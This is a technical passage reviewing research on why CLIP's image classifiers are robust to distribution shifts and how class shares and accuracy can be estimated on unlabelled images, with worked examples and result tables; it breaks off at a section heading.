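CLIP's high effective robustness on sketches, renditions and oddly placed objects has two possible explanations. CLIP may be better than supervised models at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of image, or its web training data may have included more kinds of image. If the first explanation is right, CLIP's advantage should extend to images that are rare on the web, such as those from an unusual sensor, but there is no reason to expect this if the second is right.

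Researchers have tested these explanations by training CLIP on different data, removing training images that resemble the test sets, and computing effective robustness from more than one reference test set.

### Training CLIP on ImageNet's own images

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

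Separating the effect of language from that of the images requires a dataset with both captions and class labels. They built one, ImageNet-Captions, from the text that Flickr users had written for ImageNet's photographs:

1. They took the 14.2 million web addresses in a 2011 release of ImageNet and kept the Flickr images that belonged to the usual 1,000 classes. This left 642,147 images.
2. They dropped images outside the standard training set and removed profane text, which left 463,622.
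3. They joined each photograph's title, tags and description into a caption. About 94% of these texts contain the name of the class.

They then trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and ordinary classifiers with the same encoder on the class labels of the same images. The best CLIP model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R. The CLIP models fell on roughly the same line as the classifiers, so learning from captions had given them no effective robustness. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy, but the models stayed on the line.

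The opposite experiment keeps the web images and removes most of the language. YFCC-15M contains nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images, and CLIP models trained on it have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the YFCC images alone using SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average over the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar, although its training used captions only to find class names.

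The remaining two candidates, prompting and contrastive training, also failed to explain the robustness. In over a hundred combinations of templates and class names, prompts raised effective robustness only by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause. Language helps indirectly, because it lets people collect varied images from the web without labelling them consistently.

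*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez et al., 2023) confirmed the main result on a wider range of models. It compared 16 CLIP image encoders, covering five architectures and six web datasets, with supervised models and with the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. The supervised and ImageNet-Captions models had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

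They also found that in most of the robust CLIP models, a few coordinates of the image vector are far larger than the rest, while none of the models without effective robustness has such outliers. Checking for outliers requires neither labels nor access to the training data. But CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lack them and still keep much of their robustness, so a model without outliers may still be robust. The check also doesn't measure how accurate a model is on a particular set of images.

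### Removing images similar to the test images

"Training distribution" covers a lot, and the simplest version of the idea is that web data contains near-copies of the test images. In LAION-400M, 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* tested this by making LAION no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. The procedure was as follows:

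1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training images with simple captions.
2. Measure the similarity $s$ of two images as the cosine similarity of their vectors from a CLIP image encoder.
3. For each test image $t$, find its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image $z$.
4. Remove every LAION image $x$ that is closer to $t$ than that:

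$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

5. Train a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on what remains.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, unpruned | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
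| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy of 68%, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The unpruned model scores 36 points higher and the model pruned against ImageNet-Sketch scores 31 points higher, so training images that closely match the test images account for only about 5 of the 36 points. Pruning against ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet removed fewer than 300,000 images and changed accuracy very little.

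### Removing a whole style

The pruning left many sketches in the data, however, because it removed only those that resembled a particular test image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned set were renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and similar images, compared with at least 7.9% in the unpruned data. The model could therefore still learn what drawings look like.

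To remove the style itself from the training data, they labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging mainly by whether the image kept fine texture, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. With thresholds strict enough for 98% precision, they obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets the same way, since ImageNet-R, for instance, includes some ordinary photographs.

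They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on datasets of equal size. The scores below are average accuracies in percent on the cleaned test sets. Five of these sets, including ImageNet's validation set, contain natural images, and seven contain renditions.

| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
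| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The ratio between the first two models' accuracies was about 0.4 on most rendition sets, and it stayed nearly constant as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the result to hold for larger datasets, though 57 million images is far fewer than the 400 million used to train the original CLIP.

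Unlike the natural set, the random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs of tattoos. The dataset in the third row of the table avoids this complication by adding only clear renditions, which restored all of the lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't control which objects the renditions show, so some of the gain could come from extra images of particular classes.

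On the natural-image test sets ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, the model trained without renditions had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects therefore doesn't depend on renditions in its training data. It may depend on the variety of LAION's photographs, which this experiment didn't change.

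### New combinations of class and style

The results of the two pruning experiments are consistent if CLIP can combine what it learns from different images. A model trained on photographs of dogs and cats, and on sketches of cats, might recognise a sketch of a dog. Similarity pruning removes the sketches of dogs that look like the test images but leaves sketches of other things, from which the model could still learn the style. Removing the whole style removes those sketches too.

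In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with DomainNet, whose classes appear in several styles. They trained small CLIP models on photographs of all the classes plus various kinds of drawings, keeping the training sets similar in size. They then tested every model on sketches of the same held-out classes, with all of DomainNet's class names as candidates.

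| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes, and four other styles | 28.1 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet, and four other styles | 36.9 |
| Sketches of all DomainNet classes, and four other styles | 44.3 |

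Training on other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles) raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, even when the DomainNet training data contained no sketches. So CLIP generalises to a new style to some extent, but its accuracy stays well below the 44.3% it reaches when trained with sketches of the right classes.

Adding sketches of some DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy on the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that if all the sketches in training belong to certain classes, the model can learn to assume that any sketch belongs to one of them. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the candidate answers, accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. Familiarity with a style can therefore hurt accuracy when the training data includes that style for only some of the candidate classes.

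Combination failed almost completely on quick doodles. A model trained on the other styles and some doodles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7% of doodles from the remaining classes. Removing the style name from the captions made the final image vectors of doodles more like those of other images, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 0.7%. Doodles shared fewer intermediate features with other styles, which suggests that the model had learned to process them separately.

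These models trained on roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, and the captions for the drawings came from templates. The pattern held for three base datasets, several image encoders and SigLIP's objective, but the exact percentages probably don't apply to a model trained on billions of pairs.

Kempf and colleagues also qualify the conclusion that language plays no direct part in robustness. Both supervised classifiers and CLIP became more robust as the mix of styles grew, but CLIP remained more robust than the classifiers on the same mixes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason. The supervised classifiers had to learn the combined classes of ImageNet and DomainNet, so this comparison is less closely matched than the one on ImageNet-Captions.

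### Using two reference test sets

The experiments so far changed the training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) instead changes how robustness is measured, because ImageNet, the usual reference set, is closer to the training data of some models than of others.

They showed how much the choice of reference test set matters by comparing models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. When ImageNet was the reference, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and so appeared more robust. When the reference was a test set made from YFCC, the ranking reversed.

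Suppose two models both score 50% on the shifted set. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC. Model B, trained on YFCC, scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on YFCC. For either reference set, the baseline predicts a shifted accuracy of 50% from a reference accuracy of 60%, and 32% from a reference accuracy of 40%. With ImageNet as the reference, A has an effective robustness of zero and B has 18 points. With YFCC as the reference, these values are swapped. Each model looks robust when the reference set is unlike its training data, because its low reference accuracy leads to a low prediction.

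Shi and colleagues therefore use two reference sets, one for each training distribution. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on them, the predicted shifted accuracy is

$$\beta(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b)\bigr)}$$

and effective robustness is the measured shifted accuracy minus $\beta(x,y)$. On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. In the example, a plane that weights the two references equally gives A and B the same prediction.

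LAION and YFCC have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues made the second reference set by searching the captions for ImageNet's class names. They kept images that matched exactly one class and held out 50 per class, which gave 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. They fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, 15 million LAION pairs, or mixtures of the two.

The next table shows how well each method predicted the shifted accuracy of all 107 models. It also shows the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained on LAION alone.

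| Shifted set | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, two references | Effective robustness of LAION models, ImageNet only | Effective robustness of LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | -0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | -0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | -1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | | | 5.96 | 0.00 |

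Using two references instead of ImageNet alone reduced the typical prediction error on ImageNet-R from 9.2 points to 1.3. It also reduced the average effective robustness of YFCC models from 2.59 points to 0.77. The effect occurs outside language models too. Supervised ImageNet models appear more robust than CIFAR-10 models on new CIFAR-like test sets when CIFAR-10 is the only reference, but most of this advantage disappears with two references.

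Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Adding a second reference accuracy is almost certain to improve the fit, because it also indicates which data a model was trained on. The LAION reference set probably contains some drawings too, since LAION does, so it would partly test the skill in question. The result does show that accuracy on LAION-like and ImageNet-like images together predicts accuracy on these four shifted sets well, but it doesn't change how accurate CLIP is on sketches. Crabbé and colleagues kept ImageNet as their only reference for a related reason, because they wanted to explain a difference between models that clearly exists when measured from ImageNet.

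The method has practical limits too. It needs a test set that matches each model's training data, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP and any other model whose training data isn't public. Fitting the plane takes about a hundred models, and accuracy-on-the-line has to hold for the models from each training set. It is also unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model altered after training, for example by averaging weights as in WiSE-FT.

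Predictions were less accurate for models that were not used to fit the plane. Shi and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained on the full LAION-400M. With two references, the average effective robustness of these models over the four shifted sets was 1.3 points, down from 22.6 with ImageNet alone. But on ImageNet-R they were 7.5 points more accurate than predicted. The plane was fitted to models trained on at most 15 million LAION pairs, so the gap may be an extrapolation error, or the larger dataset may have had an effect that the two reference accuracies do not capture.

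### How often a concept appears in training

The training data may lack a style, but it may also contain few images of a class in any style. Parashar and colleagues found that accuracy on a class rises with the number of captions that mention it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), which Kempf and colleagues cite, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues argue that the frequency of a concept in the training data determines how well a model performs on it. "Exponential" means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor.

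Such a relation would be useful for prediction, because anyone with access to the captions can count how often they mention each object. But common objects may be easier to recognise for reasons other than their frequency, and a caption can mention an object that the picture doesn't show. In later work on what else matters, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied why CLIP is as robust as it is to unbalanced training data. Kempf and colleagues cite them for the finding that the class distribution and rich captions both affect CLIP's robustness.

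The experiments on styles also show why counting training examples per class is too crude for a shifted test set. Every model in the DomainNet experiment was trained on photographs of all the classes, yet accuracy on the same sketches ranged from 19% to 44% depending on which drawings were in the training data. A count of captions containing "dog" mixes photographs with sketches. Counting only sketches of dogs would be better, but it would still miss what the model learns from sketches of other animals. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was still nearly 45% after similarity pruning removed the closest matches to it from the training data.

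### Predicting accuracy on a new domain

ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor guide to accuracy on a new style. Among models with about 68% accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch ranges from 14% for a model trained on ImageNet to 50% for one also trained on LAION. A good score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch narrows the range of likely accuracy only for styles that are about as common in the training data as drawings. Thermal images or X-rays of parcels may be rarer. If so, the trend line for ImageNet-trained models gives a sensible cautious estimate, but actual accuracy could be lower.

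CLIP's effective robustness is more likely to carry over to a warehouse with ordinary colour cameras, because their images are photographs, and CLIP kept it on photographs when the training data contained no renditions. This argument is weaker for a fisheye lens or an infrared camera.

When the training data is public, a user can search it for the nearest neighbours of the new images without needing labels. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* reports that a LAION-trained model was right on 35% of ImageNet-Sketch images whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and on up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. The search should cover both the style in general and each class in that style, since accuracy in the doodle experiment was 51% on one group of classes and 2% on the other. The search can flag risky classes but can't estimate accuracy,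 because measuring how accuracy varies with similarity requires labelled images, and the relation may differ for another domain.

The two-reference method can't fill that gap. Fitting its plane requires the accuracy of many models on the shifted set, which requires labels for that set, and a user with those labels can measure accuracy directly. If a model's training data is secret, the user can't search it for neighbours either, and can only search a public dataset that may not resemble it. Any estimate then has to come from the new images and the model's predictions on them.

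## Estimating the class distribution of unlabelled images

The class distribution of a set of images is the share of images in each class. Anyone who estimates accuracy without labels needs these shares because they affect overall accuracy, as in the earlier example of cats and foxes. Some label-free methods, including SoftmaxCorr, a score for ranking models, also take them as an input.

Suppose a model sorts images into two classes, A and B. It recognises 70% of the images of A and 90% of the images of B. If 80% of the images show A, its accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 74\%$, and it predicts A for $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of the images. With equal shares, its accuracy is 80% and it predicts A for 40% of the images. Without labels, we can't measure accuracy per class. We only see that the model predicts A for 58% of the images, and have to estimate the true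 share of A, 80%, from that.

### Four estimators

The simplest estimator is the fraction of images predicted to be in each class. It gives A a share of 58%, which is 22 points too low. The estimate is correct only if each class gains as many images by mistake as it loses. Here, 24% of all images belong to A but are classified as B, and only 2% are wrongly classified as A.

Averaging the softmax probabilities uses more information than counting predictions. It gives the right shares if the probabilities are right on average for the new images, but a change in the shares makes the probabilities wrong. Suppose the model is calibrated for equal shares. Then 35 of every 40 images predicted as A are A, as are 15 of every 60 predicted as B, so the model gives A a probability of 87.5% when it predicts A and 25% when it predicts B. On the new images, these probabilities average $0.58 \times 0.875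 + 0.42 \times 0.25 \approx 61\%$. This is closer to the true 80% than the 58% from counting predictions, but it is still too low because the model was calibrated for equal shares.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, measure the model's errors on a labelled source set and then undo them:

1. Run the model on the source set. For each true class $k$, record the share $C_{ik}$ of its images that the model assigns to class $i$. These shares form the confusion matrix.
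2. Run the model on the new images and record the share $q_i$ of predictions for each class.
3. Solve these equations for the class shares $\pi_k$:

$$q_i = \sum_k C_{ik}\,\pi_k$$

In the two-class case, this gives

$$\pi_A = \frac{0.58 - 0.10}{0.70 - 0.10} = 0.80 .$$

The method allows the model to be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it makes three assumptions. The shift must be pure label shift, with no change in the distribution of images within each class. The source set must contain every class that occurs in the new images. And the confusion matrix must be invertible, which rules out a model that can't tell two of the classes apart.

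Sampling error grows as the classes get harder to distinguish. With 1,000 new images, the 58% figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, which becomes 2.6 points after dividing by 0.60. If the model labelled 55% of A's images and 45% of B's as A, the divisor would be 0.10 and the error would be ten times as large as in the raw count. The estimate can also fall outside the possible range. With the original divisor, if the model predicted A for only 5% of the images, the formula would give A a share of -8%. If there are enough images to rule out chance, an impossible share shows that at least one assumption is false.

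Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed a method that needs no confusion matrix. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the class of each image and estimating each class's share of the unlabelled images. Let $f_k(x)$ be the model's probability for class $k$ given image $x$, and $c_k$ that class's share of the source set.

1. Start with a guess for the shares $\pi_k$, such as the source shares.
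2. Adjust each image's probabilities to that guess:

$$g_k(x) = \frac{(\pi_k/c_k)\,f_k(x)}{\sum_j (\pi_j/c_j)\,f_j(x)}$$

3. Average $g_k(x)$ over all the images to get new shares, and repeat until they stop changing.

The estimate for A starts at 50%, moves to 61%, 68% and 72%, and eventually reaches 80%. The first step gives the same result as averaging the softmax probabilities. Like inversion, the method assumes label shift. It also needs the source shares $c_k$ and probabilities calibrated on the source set.

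### Using a reference set as the source

A zero-shot model has no labelled source set for computing a confusion matrix. A labelled reference test set can serve this purpose, but only if the model makes the same errors on the new images.

Suppose the 70% and 90% in the example were measured on photographs, but the new images are drawings, and the model recognises 50% of the drawings of A and 90% of the drawings of B. If 80% of the drawings show A, the model predicts A for 42% of all the drawings, and inversion gives a share of $(0.42 - 0.10)/0.60 = 53\%$ for A. Combining this share with the accuracies from the photographs gives an estimated overall accuracy of 79%, while the true accuracy is 58%. The calculation attributes the missing predictions of A to a shortage of A images, when they are missing because drawings of A are harder to recognise.

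Labelling a few of the new images would give a more suitable confusion matrix, but a few may not be enough. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used ten labelled images per class to estimate the class shares by inversion, then adjusted CLIP's predictions to match. Accuracy fell on 13 of 17 image datasets, for example from 68.9% to 63.3% on ImageNet-R. The same adjustment raised accuracy on all 17 when it used the true shares, so the problem was the estimated shares. Ten images are too few to measure a class's errors. If the model recognises 60% of a class, an estimate of that rate from ten images has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and the confusion matrix for ImageNet has a million entries.

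### The model's preference for some classes

CLIP predicts some classes too often even when all classes are equally common. On ImageNet's balanced validation set, the average predicted probability of each class should be 0.001. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, it ranges from below 0.0005 to above 0.002, according to *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Class frequencies estimated by averaging softmax probabilities can therefore be wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction, even without distribution shift.

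The usual explanation is that web captions mention some things far more often than others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image depends on how well the image fits the class and on how common the class is:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

If CLIP's probabilities reflect the web, they include the web's $P(y)$. This argument is a little loose, because CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to choose from a fixed list of classes. Nobody can look up CLIP's $P(y)$, either. Kahana, Cohen and Hoshen (2022), in *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors*, point out that older methods for correcting label shift need the training distribution of the labels, so they don't apply to CLIP.

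Suppose the model in the example makes the same predictions as before, but its probabilities are calibrated for web data in which A has a 25% share. Its probability for A is then 70% when it predicts A and 10% when it predicts B. If we give expectation-maximisation the source shares of 25% and 75%, it again estimates that 80% of the new images show A. If we assume equal source shares instead, the estimate is 34%.

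Predictions on unlabelled images can't by themselves separate the model's bias towards certain classes from the true class shares. If CLIP labels 40% of a wildlife camera's pictures "fox", there may be many foxes, or CLIP may predict "fox" too often. Every correction therefore needs some outside knowledge or assumption.

### Corrections that use a known distribution

Sometimes the user knows the class shares, perhaps from a warehouse's stock records. Kahana and colleagues use this knowledge to train a small network on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. They train it to keep its labels close to CLIP's own and its average prediction close to the known distribution. Assuming equal shares, they raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 from 57.6% to 60.4% on ImageNet and from 85.2% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10. The classes do have equal shares in both test sets, and neither test set is shifted.

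They also choose prompts without labels, by taking the prompt whose predictions come closest to the known distribution. On a set of face photographs, the best match among six prompts was "a person of age {}", which also had the smallest average error, 8.0 years. The worst match, "a photo from my {} birthday", had the largest error, 14.4 years.

OTTER, the method of Shin and colleagues, needs no training. It assigns all the images at once, minimising the sum of $-\log f_k(x)$ over the assigned labels while giving each class its specified share. Suppose two images have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 for class 1, and 0.6 and 0.9 for class 2. Ordinary classification puts both in class 2. If the user specifies equal shares, OTTER moves the first image to class 1, because this increases the sum less than moving the second would.

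With the true class shares, OTTER raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 68.9% to 72.4% on ImageNet-R and from 39.8% to 44.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. Shin and colleagues prove that under pure label shift, and with probabilities calibrated on the source, using the true shares gives the best possible predictions even if the source shares are unknown. They also prove that using the class counts from the model's own predictions leaves those predictions unchanged, so counting can't provide the shares OTTER needs.

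### Corrections that use only unlabelled images

Zhu and colleagues estimate the preference itself. Their method, Frolic, relies on a property of calibrated models: on the data for which a model is calibrated, the average probability of a class equals its share. The bias correction works as follows:

1. Group the new images by predicted class, and average the softmax probabilities within each group $j$ to get a vector $s_j$.
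2. Find the shares $\beta$ that reproduce themselves:

$$\beta = \sum_j \beta_j\, s_j$$

3. Subtract $\ln \beta_k$ from the score of each class $k$ before the softmax.
4. Predict again and repeat until $\beta$ changes by less than 1%.

For the model with probabilities of 70% and 10%, the equation is $\beta_A = 0.7\,\beta_A + 0.1\,(1-\beta_A)$. Its solution is 25%, which is the web share we set in the example. In general the answer is approximate, because the method uses predicted classes in place of true ones. When Zhu and colleagues used true labels for the grouping, average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 70.9% to 71.9%, so grouping errors had lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

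This correction alone raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 68.7% to 69.7% on ImageNet, and from 58.5% to 61.2% on average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The full method also uses class descriptions from a language model and a second classifier built from the statistics of the unlabelled images.

Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, introduced a simpler correction called DRC. It first subtracts a blend of the average vectors of similar images from each image's vector. It then averages the softmax probabilities over the unlabelled images, giving confident predictions more weight, and subtracts the logarithm of each class's average from that class's score. On ten datasets without an ImageNet-type shift, the second step alone raised average accuracy from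 64.6% to 68.4%, and adding the first brought it to 68.7%. Seol and colleagues did use labels, choosing two of DRC's settings by accuracy on labelled validation images. They also took the uncorrected accuracies from an earlier paper and averaged each image's vector with that of its mirror image, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

The table gives the change in accuracy in points for CLIP's ViT-B/16. A dash means that the paper gives no result for that set.

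| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTTER, with the true shares | +2.7 | – | +3.5 | +4.7 | – |
| Frolic, full method | +2.2 | +2.5 | +3.0 | +5.0 | +9.8 |
| DRC | +1.8 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +3.9 | -0.2 |

All three methods gain more on sketches than on ImageNet itself, possibly because a sketch gives the model weaker evidence about the class, so the preference determines more of the predictions. Little of Frolic's large gain on ImageNet-A comes from the correction, since CLIP with language-model descriptions and no correction already scored 59.7% there, compared with 60.4% for the full method.

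Removing CLIP's preference gives the best predictions when all classes are equally common, as they nearly are in most benchmarks. For a camera that mostly photographs foxes, the user would have to add $\ln \pi_k$ to each score, where $\pi_k$ is the true share of class $k$. DRC's average also mixes CLIP's preference with the true shares, so its correction lowers the fox score when foxes are common, even if CLIP has no preference for them.

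### Images that arrive one at a time

The methods described so far need a whole collection of images. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, a survey by Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), treats a continuous stream of images as a separate setting, in which the model has to keep adapting as images arrive. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts expectation-maximisation to this setting. After each image, the method re-estimates the class shares from all the predictions so far and blends the result with a prior guess. The weight of the data grows in proportion to the number of images seen, so the length of the stream must be known in advance.

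ImageNet accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/16 rose from 68.8% to 71.3%. The average gain on 13 other datasets, calculated from their individual scores, was about 1.5 points. None of those 13 is a shifted version of ImageNet.

Two steps of the method are questionable for a stream with unequal class shares. Han and colleagues assume that the source shares are equal, which is hard to reconcile with the uneven probabilities that Zhu and colleagues measured. They then divide each class's probability by its estimated share, although with equal source shares Bayes' rule requires multiplying. If 80% of the images show A, the rest show B, and the model gives one image a 60% probability of A, multiplying by the shares raises this to 86%, while dividing lowers it to 27% and changes the prediction to B. Division makes sense if the estimate mainly reflects CLIP's preference for some classes, as it would on balanced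 benchmarks. I would not use it on a wildlife camera without checking it on labelled images first.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Imposing equal shares on unbalanced data can do more harm than leaving the preference alone. If 80% of the images show A and a method must assign half of them to each class, at least 30% of the labels will be wrong, even if the model could recognise every image. In general, with true shares $\pi_k$ and imposed shares $\hat\pi_k$, accuracy can't exceed

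$$\sum_k \min(\pi_k, \hat\pi_k) .$$

Correcting predictions with a moderately wrong class distribution may still improve them. Kahana and colleagues tested this on the face photographs by assuming bell-shaped age distributions with different means. Uncorrected CLIP was wrong by 8.0 years on average. The correction reduced the error to 5.7 years when the assumed mean age was 33, close to the truth, and to 7.1 years when it was 40. With an assumed mean of 45, the error rose to 9.3 years. In a two-class simulation by Shin and colleagues, errors in the supplied class shares lowered OTTER's accuracy, but it still beat the uncorrected classifier when the label shift was severe.

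A method that needs tuning can lower accuracy even when it is given the correct class shares. Shin and colleagues also tested prior matching, which learns a weight for each class so that the predictions fit the given distribution. They supplied the true shares but tuned the method's settings on ten labelled images per class. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 16.7% on ImageNet-R and from 79.8% to 9.5% on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects. They attribute these drops to the mismatch between the balanced tuning images and the unbalanced test sets. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell on balanced ImageNet, from 60.2% to 53.6%.

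### Comparing two unlike models

Lipton and colleagues prove that inversion finds the true shares with any model that meets their assumptions, given enough images. Two models that both meet them must therefore agree, apart from sampling error. This suggests a practical test:

1. Choose two models with different architectures and training data, such as a CLIP model and a supervised network for the same classes.
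2. Measure both confusion matrices on the same labelled reference set, and estimate the shares of the new images with each model.
3. Compute the gap between the two estimates, which is the smallest share of images that would have to change class to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|\pi_k^{(1)} - \pi_k^{(2)}\bigr|$$

4. Redraw both sets of images at random, with replacement, a few hundred times and repeat the calculation, to see how much the gap varies by chance.

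In the example with drawings, the estimated share of A from the first model was 53%. Suppose a second model recognises 80% of A and 95% of B in photographs, but only 75% of A and still 95% of B in drawings. It predicts A for 61% of the drawings, and inversion with the photograph rates gives a share of 75%. With 1,000 drawings and a large reference set, a gap of 21 points is far too large to be due to chance, so at least one model's error rates must have changed between photographs and drawings.

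A wide gap is a reason to distrust the accuracy estimate as well as the shares. Combining each share with the first model's class accuracies on photographs gives estimates of 79% and 75% for that model's overall accuracy. Both are far above the true 58%, so averaging them would not help.

A narrow gap between the two models' estimates is weaker evidence, because both can be wrong by a similar amount. If the second model recognised only 56% of the drawings of A, its estimate would be 54%, almost the same as the first model's and just as wrong. Models trained on similar web data may well fail on the same images, so the two models should differ as much as possible.

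When there are only a few classes, labelling a random sample is often the better way to estimate their shares. With 200 labelled images, the margin of error for a share of 80% is about 5.5 percentage points. With a thousand classes, most would not appear in a sample of that size.

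## Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

The class shares of the new images don't show how many images of each class the model gets right. The model's confidence in each prediction may help, since it can be computed without labels. But the same images and confidences could occur whether the predictions were all right or all wrong.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on estimating accuracy without labels. Suppose we know the reference distribution perfectly, including its labels, and the distribution of the new images, but not their labels. We can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P(Y \mid X)$ for them.

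Knowing $P(Y \mid X)$ is enough to compute the accuracy of any classifier. If two different versions of $P(Y \mid X)$ fit everything that is known, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and no amount of unlabelled data shows which version is true. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

The two-class model from the previous section shows how much the assumption matters. It recognises 70% of A and 90% of B, and the reference set has equal numbers of each. On the new images, it predicts A 58% of the time. Under label shift, 80% of the new images show A and accuracy is 74%. Suppose instead that the shift is covariate shift and that all images with the same prediction look alike. On the reference set, 87.5% of the images predicted as A are A, and 75% of those predicted as B are B. These proportions carry over to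 the new images, so accuracy is $0.58 \times 0.875 + 0.42 \times 0.75 \approx 82\%$. The predictions are the same in both cases, so no method can give the right answer for both.

Estimation under covariate shift also requires the reference set to already contain every kind of new image. A reference set of photographs doesn't meet this requirement if the new images are sketches.

One way to estimate accuracy without labels is to make an assumption about the classifier instead of the distribution shift. For example, if we assume the classifier is calibrated on the new images, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But checking that assumption requires labels.

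### Three ways to turn confidence into accuracy

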